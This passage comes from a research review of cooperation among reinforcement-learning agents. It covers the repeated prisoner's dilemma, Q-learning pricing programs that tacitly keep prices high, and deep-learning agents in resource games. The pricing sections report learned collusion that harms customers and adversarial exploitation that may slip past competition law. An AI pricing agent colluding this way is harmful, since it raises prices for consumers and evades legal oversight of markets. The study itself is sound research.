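With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this gives the threshold of 1/2 from earlier. At γ = 0.6, cooperating has a value of 7.5 and defecting 7.3, so the policy holds by a narrow margin. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the partner cooperates then too. After one player has defected alone, the partner will defect, and the best reply is to defect as well, which has a value of 5.5, compared with 3.3 for cooperating.

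With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor needed to make win-stay, lose-shift stable is (5−3)/(3−1) = 1. No discount factor below 1 is enough, so even an extremely patient learner would gain by defecting against a partner who uses the strategy. Grim trigger can still be stable in this game.

Bertrand and colleagues ran their own simulations in a much easier game. A lone defector earns only 0.2 points more than under mutual cooperation, while mutual defection earns each player 1.6 points less, so the threshold for γ is 0.125. They set γ to 0.6 and ran 100 pairs at each combination of learning and exploration rates. Low rates usually led to cooperation, and an exploration rate of 0.2 eliminated it. Other payoffs gave similar results. A neural network trained first against a random player and then against itself also learned win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 training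 steps.

The proof's most restrictive assumption is that both players share one table. In the example, this is why they start cooperating in the same round. With separate tables, one player would usually switch first, cooperate alone and get 0, which might make it less likely to try again. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. The proof also assumes that the players start from mutual defection, with values in a particular range, and remember exactly one round.

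### Separate learners and useful noise

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two Expected SARSA learners with separate tables. Expected SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning, but it averages over the values of the actions the agent might take in the next situation, including exploratory ones, instead of using only the value of the best action.

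They first calculated how exploration affects stability. For payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift becomes

γ > 0.5/(1−ε)².

Without exploration, the discount factor needed for stable cooperation is the usual 1/2. If each player chooses at random 10% of the time, it rises to 0.62, and if they do so more than about 29% of the time, no discount factor is high enough. Always defecting remains stable at every exploration rate.

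Barfuss and Meylahn then asked how often learners would reach win-stay, lose-shift from random starting values. They began with an idealized learner that is given its partner's exact current strategy. If this learner completely replaces its old estimates at each update, it reaches win-stay, lose-shift from at most 1.6% of starting points. If it only partly adjusts them, with learning and exploration rates below 0.1, the share rises to between 40% and 50%.

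Real learners see only a limited sample of rounds, so their knowledge is inexact, and in these simulations that helped them cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn had the agents hold their strategies fixed for a few thousand rounds, then update from what they had observed. More than 80% of pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the share for the idealized learners, and with some settings nearly all did.

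Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that chance fluctuations knock pairs out of constant defection and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, though they have no formal theory of the fluctuations. The simulations fit this hypothesis, since the numbers of pairs in the first two strategies rise at first and then decline, while the number in the third keeps growing. Chance also helped produce cooperation in the Bush–Mosteller model, but there one lucky run of matching moves could lock it in. Here the fluctuations take a very long time to move pairs into win-stay, lose-shift, on the order of 100,000 rounds for agents that update in batches and about a million for agents that update after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation because their trials were too short and involved too little exploration.

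In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also gave each agent its own Q-table. Pairs maintained high cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high. Under less favorable settings, the agents became tolerant of each other's defections, and cooperation eventually gave way to constant defection. The failure is interesting because tolerance might look like a sign of a healthy relationship.

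What an agent observes also matters in larger groups. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and varied the number of neighbors each one played with from 1 to 12. Cooperation was highest with three neighbors. Agents with one neighbor cooperated only when they explored, while those with twelve kept switching and rarely cooperated for more than a round at a time. The agents saw how many neighbors had cooperated but not their own last move, so an agent with one neighbor could not have learned win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on both players' moves.

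### Learners with no memory

An agent with no memory has only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't punish anyone, so game theory predicts defection. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which outcomes two such learners produce most often in the long run as exploration becomes very rare. In this model, each Q-value moves toward the latest payoff, and the agents ignore future payoffs.

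Two Q-learners that use ε-greedy exploration end up defecting. To leave mutual defection, both must explore in the same round, because a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff and learns nothing in favor of cooperating. The probability that both explore is proportional to ε². Mutual cooperation can break down after only one player explores, which has a probability proportional to ε. As ε shrinks, escapes from defection therefore become rarer relative to breakdowns of cooperation.

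The result changes if agents explore bad-looking actions less often than nearly equal ones, which is known as logit exploration. A cooperating agent that values cooperation at 3 and defection at 1 will then rarely test defection. For two identical learners, Dolgopolov's condition for long-run cooperation is

2 × [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + …] < R − P.

Here q₁ = S is the value of cooperating when the pair is stuck in defection, and each later q is that value after one more round of joint cooperation. The sum stops when the estimated value of cooperating is at least that of defecting. The left side measures how hard it is to get into cooperation, and the right side measures how hard it is to get out.

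With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the values are 0, 0.3, 0.57 and 0.81. The left side is about 4.6 and the right side is 2, so the learners end up defecting. If mutual defection paid 0.5 instead of 1, the two sides would be 1.4 and 2.5, and the learners would end up cooperating. With the original payoffs and any learning rate above 1/3, both sides equal 2, and either outcome is possible.

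A high learning rate favors cooperation here because the agents switch policies after fewer joint accidents. But Bertrand and colleagues needed a low one so that occasional exploration would not disturb the sequence of policies. So advice about learning rates for one kind of learner doesn't carry over to another.

Dolgopolov's condition does not include the temptation payoff T, which is central to the usual argument about patience. Either cooperating learner could get 4 by defecting, but its table still has the old value of 1 from when both were defecting. The learners cooperate because their tables don't reflect the higher payoff, not because they weigh temptation against punishment, so this cooperation is quite different from win-stay, lose-shift.

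### The same games played by algorithms and people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a lone defector got 50 points and the other player 12, and if both defected, each got 25. The versions combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 points each) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). For people, the discount factor was the chance of another round.

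The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each version. Each agent had its own table, remembered one round, and explored less as training went on. Training stopped once neither agent had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds with learning turned off. For the human data, they combined earlier experiments with new sessions involving 240 participants.

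These are the percentages of choices that were cooperative, with algorithms first and people second:

| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest gap was at a discount factor of 0.75 and a reward of 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and algorithms almost never did. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable in that version because the discount factor is above the threshold of 2/3, so learners can fail to find a stable cooperative policy even when one exists.

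The comparison isn't entirely even, because the figures for people include their early rounds, when they were still learning, whereas the algorithms had finished training. People also changed partners between games, while each algorithm kept the same one. Kasberger and colleagues point out that the algorithms begin training with no prior knowledge, while people arrive with a lifetime of experience in cooperating and can guess at each other's intentions.

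Cooperation also depends on the training settings. Kasberger and colleagues repeated the training with far more exploration, about 1,000 random visits to each table entry instead of 20. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48, the algorithms' cooperation rate then rose above people's by 2 to 4 percentage points. With the same discount factor and a reward of 32, it fell from 38% to about 8%, and 92% of the algorithms always defected.

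The stability condition helps to explain that collapse. With a reward of 32, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is (50−32)/(32−25), or about 2.6, so the policy can't be stable at any discount factor. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium in this version, but the calculation contradicts that. Some of the cooperation at the lower exploration level probably survived only because the agents had not tested the alternatives often enough.

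### Different ways of cooperating

People and algorithms also used different strategies to cooperate. In the four versions with a discount factor of at least 0.9 and a reward of at least 40, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that between 83% and 95% of people used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or close variants. At the baseline settings, algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. They learned some tit-for-tat but relied more on win-stay, lose-shift and a policy the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift.

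That last policy is the lose-shift policy of Bertrand and colleagues, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects otherwise. In the proof, players pass through it on the way to full cooperation, but many of these algorithms stopped there. With a reward of 48, the share using it rose from 56% at a discount factor of 0.9 to 64% at 0.95. Two such players cooperate in every other round, which is why cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when future rewards were given more weight.

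Lose-shift isn't an equilibrium, because a player who knows the partner is about to cooperate could defect and get 50 instead of 48. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that it survives when both agents happen to start cooperating at about the same time and exploration stops before they discover the better reply. Keeping exploration at 5% or more made lose-shift less common but did not eliminate it. Win-stay, lose-shift became the most common policy under high exploration in the four versions most favorable to cooperation.

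Changing the starting Q-values, even to pessimistic ones, had little effect on which strategies emerged. So the range of optimistic starting values in Bertrand and colleagues' proof is sufficient for cooperation but not necessary, since two agents with separate Q-tables and plenty of early exploration can cooperate without it.

When Kasberger and colleagues kept each pair together but divided training into many separate games, the results barely changed. But when they shuffled partners within groups of ten after each game, as in the human experiments, cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the twelve versions. Lose-shift disappeared, plausibly because it works only if both players have synchronized their moves, which is harder when partners keep changing. Grim trigger supported most of the remaining cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues caution that groups of ten also trained for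 longer, which may account for part of the difference.

### When the partner switches or never cooperates

A trained learner can be slow to notice that its partner has changed. Take the simplest case, an agent that has no memory and ignores future rewards (γ = 0), with a learning rate of 0.1 and values of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Its partner has always cooperated but now starts defecting every round. The agent gets 0 each time it cooperates, so its value for cooperating shrinks by a tenth per round:

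3 → 2.7 → 2.43 → … → 1.05 → 0.94.

The agent's estimate of the value of cooperating takes 11 rounds to fall below 1. Over those rounds, the agent earns nothing and its partner earns 44 points. The agent would have switched to defection after 2 rounds with a learning rate of 0.5, and after 110 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01.

The Bush–Mosteller learner reacts faster to the same betrayal but never settles on defecting, which is the correct reply. The Q-learner does settle on it, but may keep defecting even if the partner returns to constant cooperation. Each defection then earns the agent 4, so its value for defecting rises toward 4 and it has no reason to cooperate again.

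An agent that remembers the last round can still be exploited. Suppose it has learned win-stay, lose-shift and has stopped updating its table, like the algorithms that Kasberger and colleagues measured after training. It meets a partner that always defects. After mutual defection, the agent cooperates and gets 0, while the partner gets 4. The agent treats this as a loss and defects in the next round, so both get 1. It then cooperates again.

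The cycle repeats forever, so the agent averages 0.5 points a round and the defector 2.5, although the agent could get 1 a round by always defecting. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the strategies that people favored, would lose only the first round to this partner. Cooperating after mutual defection lets two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a mistake, but it also lets a constant defector exploit such a player every second round.

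An agent that kept learning would begin to correct the problem, but it would alternate between defecting and trying to cooperate as it did so. With γ = 0.6, α = 0.1 and the values from the stability calculation, its first failed attempt to restore cooperation lowers the value of that move from 7.5 to 7.08. Defecting now has the higher value, 7.3, but that value was also learned with the old partner. Three rounds of mutual defection follow. The first comes right after the agent's lone cooperation, so it changes a different entry in the table, but the other two lower the value of defecting to 6.92, and the agent tries cooperating again. It will keep making these attempts until both values have fallen far enough to reflect its current partner.

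## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high than if both cut them. Kasberger and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma is a pricing game with only two prices. Here, the sellers' cooperation harms their customers. Economists call it collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never communicate. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, so two programs that learned on their own to keep prices high might escape it.

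### Two learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each of two sellers pays 1 to supply a unit. A seller that charges p has an appeal of x = e^(4 × (2 − p)), and customers divide between the sellers accordingly:

seller 1's share of customers = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1)

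The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. At a price of about 1.473, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. The two sellers' joint profit is highest at about 1.925, the price a monopolist would set. If these were the only two prices, the formula would give the following profits per 100 potential customers, with the seller's profit first and the rival's second:

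| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.925** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.473** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

These payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation.

In the experiment, each seller was a program that could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It observed both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations and a Q-table with 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. Each program explored by choosing prices at random, always at first and then less and less often. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% were after a million. Training ended when neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from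 about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on the amount of exploration.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Over 1,000 pairs, the average gain was 85%, or a profit of about 32 per 100 potential customers for each seller, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. It stayed between 70% and 90% across different learning rates and speeds at which exploration faded. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. About 64% of the pairs kept their prices constant, while the rest cycled through two or more price combinations. Both sellers charged the same constant price in only slightly more than a quarter of pairs.

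To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make collusion rational. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival, also priced almost competitively.

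### What follows a price cut

The best-known evidence comes from Calvano and colleagues, who forced one seller in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both sellers follow their learned policies again. The table shows how pairs that had settled at a price of 1.78 responded, on average, when one seller cut to 1.58. The demand formula gives the profits, again per 100 potential customers.

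| Period | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 35 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 25 | 25 |

From period 3, both prices climb back toward 1.78, usually reaching it after five to seven periods. The algorithm that cut its price gains about 3 points in period 1, loses about 7 in period 2, and loses a little more as prices recover. Such cuts reduced its discounted long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of them were unprofitable.

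Calvano and colleagues see this as a learned system of reward and punishment, and two details support their view. In period 2 the cheater could return to 1.78, but it keeps its price low, as if it had learned to expect a price war. And after a small forced cut, both sellers go on to charge even less than the cheater did. A system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not move further away first.

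None of the programs learned grim trigger. They explored so much that one seller would soon have cut its price by accident, and both would then have kept their prices low permanently.

### Punishment or unfinished learning

Calvano and co-authors later distinguished genuine collusion from spurious collusion, a distinction summarized in *Learning to Charge More* (2025). Collusion is genuine if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains it, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to learn that undercutting would raise their profits. Several groups of researchers suspect that much of the collusion in these simulations is spurious.

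One argument is that outdated estimates can keep prices high, just as they sustained cooperation between Dolgopolov's memoryless learners. Suppose two sellers without memory both charge 1.925 and each earns 33.7. Each still values the low price at 22.3, which is what it earned when both charged that price. Undercutting would now earn 36.8, but a seller discovers this only by experimenting. When one seller does undercut, the other soon follows. Each then earns 22.3 and lowers its estimate of the low price, and both may return to the high one.

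Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it keeps prices high without punishment. The remedy is synchronous updating, in which a program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's latest price. Each seller would then find that a lower price earns 36.8 instead of 33.7, and would cut its price. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker and colleagues traced high prices to the lack of such updating in simulations of memoryless learners, and Banchio and Mantegazza proved that synchronous updating prevents the collusion.

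This shows that high prices alone are not evidence of punishment. But it doesn't fully explain Calvano and colleagues' original experiment, in which the programs had memory and raised prices very little without it.

Abada and Lambin blame imperfect exploration instead. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a supporting study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. Calvano and colleagues, however, found that more exploration made equilibrium play more common, while profits stayed high. The timing of exploration may explain part of the disagreement. Calvano and colleagues' programs explored most when the rival was also pricing nearly at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude with a random rival, because that rival doesn't punish anything. By the time the rival has a settled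 policy, the program has almost stopped testing alternatives.

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the 2026 journal version, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. They also object that the sellers in these experiments use the same algorithm, settings and price list, and start at the same moment. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange that, and a firm would have little reason to keep to it, because the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried did better than Q-learning.

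Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that training is slow. Even if a period lasts only a few minutes, hundreds of thousands of them take years. They replied that profits begin to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them. Training in simulations solves the problem only if a program can collude with a rival it did not train with.

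### Testing the punishment directly

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then stopped all learning and examined the finished policies. Their results closely matched those of the original test. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

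They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded in much the same way, cutting its own price from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 pairs, and prices then returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction earlier. This doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, which can react to any departure from the agreed price, but it would be odd for a seller to punish a price increase that benefits it.

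The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of learned cooperation than it seems. When both sellers' policies are fixed, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices always leads to the same next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 cases (89%), all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or price cycle, so the sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found that 92% of their pairs of programs returned from every starting point, but they took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

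This finding isn't conclusive, because a strategy can lead players back to cooperation from any situation and still deter cheating. Win-stay, lose-shift does both in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, if the players are patient enough.

Calculating each seller's best possible reply gives stronger evidence. If one seller's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem with 225 situations, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved exactly. On average, a seller could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% by switching to its best reply. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

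Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium, with very small losses in the others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible. As they understand it, Calvano and colleagues checked whether a seller at its usual prices could gain by changing one move and then returning to its learned policy. Their own calculation allows a seller to leave its usual prices and keep deviating. A single price cut can reduce a seller's profit even when a longer plan that begins with that cut would increase it.

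Some of the gap comes from shorter training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million periods, whether or not the policies had settled. When they retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. That is a small sample, but the result still conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that even a very smart opponent could barely exploit a trained program.

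The trained sellers also did badly against a rival that would actually punish them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each one with a grim-trigger seller, which charges a high price until its rival undercuts it and then prices low permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers had undercut it. A hand-written rule that punished a rival for exactly as long as it undercut fitted into the same Q-table, so the table's size was not the obstacle.

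The rival's reaction therefore deters the simplest form of cheating but not the most profitable one. Prices stay high because neither program ever tries the most profitable form.

### Meeting a new rival

Calvano and colleagues also matched the trained programs with new partners, with exploration turned off but learning left on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs adapted, it recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

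Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test without further learning, using 2,000 random matches. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. If both sellers charged those prices, the profit gain would fall from about 87% to 22%, almost the same as in the original test. Sellers from pairs that had settled on identical prices did no better when matched with each other.

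This happens because each pair learns a route back to high prices as well as the prices themselves. Suppose that after a price war at 1.54, one pair has learned to move together to 1.66 and then to 1.78, while another pair climbs through 1.62 instead. If a seller from the first pair is matched with one from the second, then after a price war they will charge 1.66 and 1.62, a combination that neither has encountered on its way up. Their table entries for that combination come mostly from early training, when the rival was pricing at random. Their next prices could therefore be almost anything, including another cut, which leads to another unfamiliar combination.

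Separately trained agents can cooperate more easily in the prisoner's dilemma because it has only four situations. Two agents that have each learned win-stay, lose-shift can cooperate with each other immediately. With 15 prices, the pricing game has 225 situations and far more ways to coordinate, so two pairs of agents are unlikely to learn the same one.

Eschenbaum and Zahn, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion broke down outside the training environment and that programs tended toward competitive prices. Further learning restored collusion, but only in the environment where that learning took place. A later version of the work, written with Mellgren, describes the problem as overfitting, meaning that a program has adapted too closely to the rival it trained with. Collusion survived a change of rival when each program received only its own last price as input, which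 gave it far fewer situations to respond to. This suggests that firms could make collusion more robust by coordinating the design of their software.

These results count against a common argument for training by self-play, which is that it produces strategies that work against many different opponents. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends self-play on these grounds. Most of what a program learns from playing itself carries over to other opponents in zero-sum games such as Go, but pricing is different because success depends on both sellers following the same convention.

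### Faster learners

Programs that use neural networks can learn to collude much faster than ordinary Q-learning, because what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, since updated) reviews this work. Hettich found in 2021 that a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, reached collusive prices sooner than ordinary Q-learning. Frick reported in 2026 that a more modern method, soft actor-critic, can reach high prices after much shorter training, even when sellers can choose any price rather than one from a list. Other studies in the review found that the strength of collusion depends on both the algorithm and the market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that, in some runs, faster algorithms arrived at collusive policies that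 were best replies to each other, so the high prices in those runs did not result from a failure to optimize. These faster results also weaken den Boer and colleagues' objection about speed.

A seller with a better algorithm than its rival may exploit the rival instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes a test in which a deep Q-network did this to an ordinary Q-learner. Rocher et al. (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, studied deliberate exploitation by training a Q-learner against a copy of itself, then replacing the copy with an attacker. They call the result adversarial collusion because one firm can bring it about alone, and they warn that existing competition law might not cover it.

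In a 2024 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues also had ChatGPT play their repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It cooperated about as often as people did when the discount factor and the reward for cooperation were in the middle of their ranges, but it responded less than people and Q-learners to changes in those two settings. A chatbot acting as a seller might therefore keep its price high even where undercutting is clearly more profitable, or cut it where keeping it high would earn more over time. However, the game is a very simplified market with only two prices, and ChatGPT had not learned its behavior from profits in the game.

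### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2024 paper, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how profit margins changed as stations adopted it. According to a summary by Bertrand and colleagues, adoption raised margins only where several competing stations used the software. Better demand predictions or lower costs would not easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. Margins also rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

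The study can't show how the software kept margins high. The stations' programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may simply have stopped testing lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) offers another possible explanation, that handing pricing to an algorithm commits a firm to a fixed way of responding to a rival's prices. If the rival can count on those responses, its best reply may be to charge more, even though nobody has threatened anything.

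It is also unclear how closely the simulations resemble the software in use. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing programs work, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used. Researchers had to force price changes and inspect the programs' complete policies to distinguish between the explanations in simulations. Price records from petrol stations show only what the software did in the situations that arose.

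## Neural-network agents sharing resources in simulated worlds

In every game so far, an agent cooperated by choosing one move or one price, but most real cooperation takes a long series of actions. People who share a fishing ground have to learn where the fish are, how to catch them and how many to leave for others, and no single step in a day's fishing is the cooperative one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats cooperation as a property of a whole policy.

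Such games have no payoff table, so the researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, estimated one. They trained some agents in conditions that produced cooperative policies and others in conditions that produced selfish ones. They then matched the agents in every combination and used the average rewards as R, T, S and P. The agents used deep Q-networks because each situation in these games is an image of part of the world, which would make a Q-table far too large.

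### Apples and a tagging beam

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Removing the other agent earns no points, so its only benefit is time alone with the apples.

The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents with plenty of apples mostly left each other alone. Agents with few apples, or with a rival they could remove for a long time, fired often. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

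When the estimated payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents alternately tag each other, so each gets some time alone. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone and earns even less than they do.

The peaceful agents were not reciprocating. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing a rival. The agents also acted only on what they could currently see, so they could not punish a partner for something it had done earlier.

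More patient agents were more aggressive, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience usually favors cooperation. In Gathering, aggression brings more reward only later, because an agent has to spend time aiming before it can have the apples to itself.

Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are near the prey when it is caught. The cooperative policy is harder to learn in this game, and larger networks cooperated more. The blog post *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017) suggested that trained agents approximate the rational agent of economic theory. The effect of network size shows that this approximation is rough, since the difficulty of learning a policy would not matter to a perfectly rational agent. The default networks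 had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so these results do not establish a general link between capability and aggression.

### Tit-for-tat without a cooperate button

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, doubted that self-play would discover reciprocity. They trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with another common learning method, policy gradient, and let them remember the previous round. The pairs cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every single round, so that there was no dilemma left. The researchers therefore built reciprocity into an agent, which they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works in four steps:

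1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns two policies through self-play. For the cooperative policy, both copies receive the sum of their rewards. For the selfish policy, each receives only its own.
2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and checks each of its partner's actions. If an action differs from the one the cooperative policy would take, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating, and the agent adds it to a running total.
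3. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects while the agent cooperates gains 1 point over mutual cooperation. The partner loses 2 points in a round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner gains 2 points by defecting, and one round of punishment only cancels that gain, so the agent would punish for two rounds.

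Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in a game called Coins, in which two players move around a 5-by-5 board. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows the average score of the agent on the left.

| Agent | With a cooperator | With a defector | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 |
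| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 2 |

Grim trigger behaved like a constant defector even when its partner cooperated, because this version switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner took any action that its own cooperative policy would not have taken. Two cooperative players can walk to the same coin by different routes, and grim trigger counts the difference as defection. amTFT ignores the difference because the partner gains nothing from it. The pricing algorithms had a similar weakness when they met new rivals.

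A partner facing amTFT earned 65 by cooperating. Defecting earned it only 32, but that is still far more than the 2 a defector earned against another defector. Each time amTFT forgives, a constant defector can exploit it again, and in an endless game this would never stop. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

They also paired a fixed amTFT agent with a selfish agent that was still learning. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more than when the fixed agent always defected. When the fixed agent always cooperated, the selfish agent learned to exploit it. The researchers could not repeat this test in their other game, a version of Pong, because training became unstable.

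The method requires the agent to see what its partner does, know how the partner's rewards work, and simulate the game accurately. It also assumes that there is essentially one way to cooperate. If players could divide the gains in several ways, they would first have to agree on one, a problem Lerer and Peysakhovich did not address.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

An agent often cannot see what its partner is doing. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed a variant that uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn by cooperating with a cooperator and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector.

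With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, those two amounts are 3 and 0. A slightly lenient agent might set its threshold a tenth of the way from 3 to 0, at 2.7. If its partner starts defecting after 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average falls to 2.86, then 2.73, then 2.61, so the agent responds only after the third defection. If the partner then cooperates while the agent defects, the agent earns 4 a round, and two such rounds bring its average back up to 2.72. Compared with continued mutual cooperation, the partner has gained 3 points by defecting and lost 6 by making amends, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to giving flowers to apologize.

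They tried the method in a game called Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. If an agent leaves them alone, they swim across, mature, and are worth 3 points to the other agent. The conditional agents kept cooperating with partners who left the young fish, but soon stopped cooperating with partners who took everything.

Rewards also depend on luck, so an agent following this rule can mistake bad luck for betrayal. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of someone who must divide money by choosing one of two dice. One die usually produces an even split and the other rarely does. If a well-meaning person chooses the first die and it produces an uneven split, an agent that looks only at its own reward will classify that person as a defector, but an agent that considers the expected result of the choice, as amTFT does,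 will not. People often make the same mistake in experiments, judging the outcome more than the choice.

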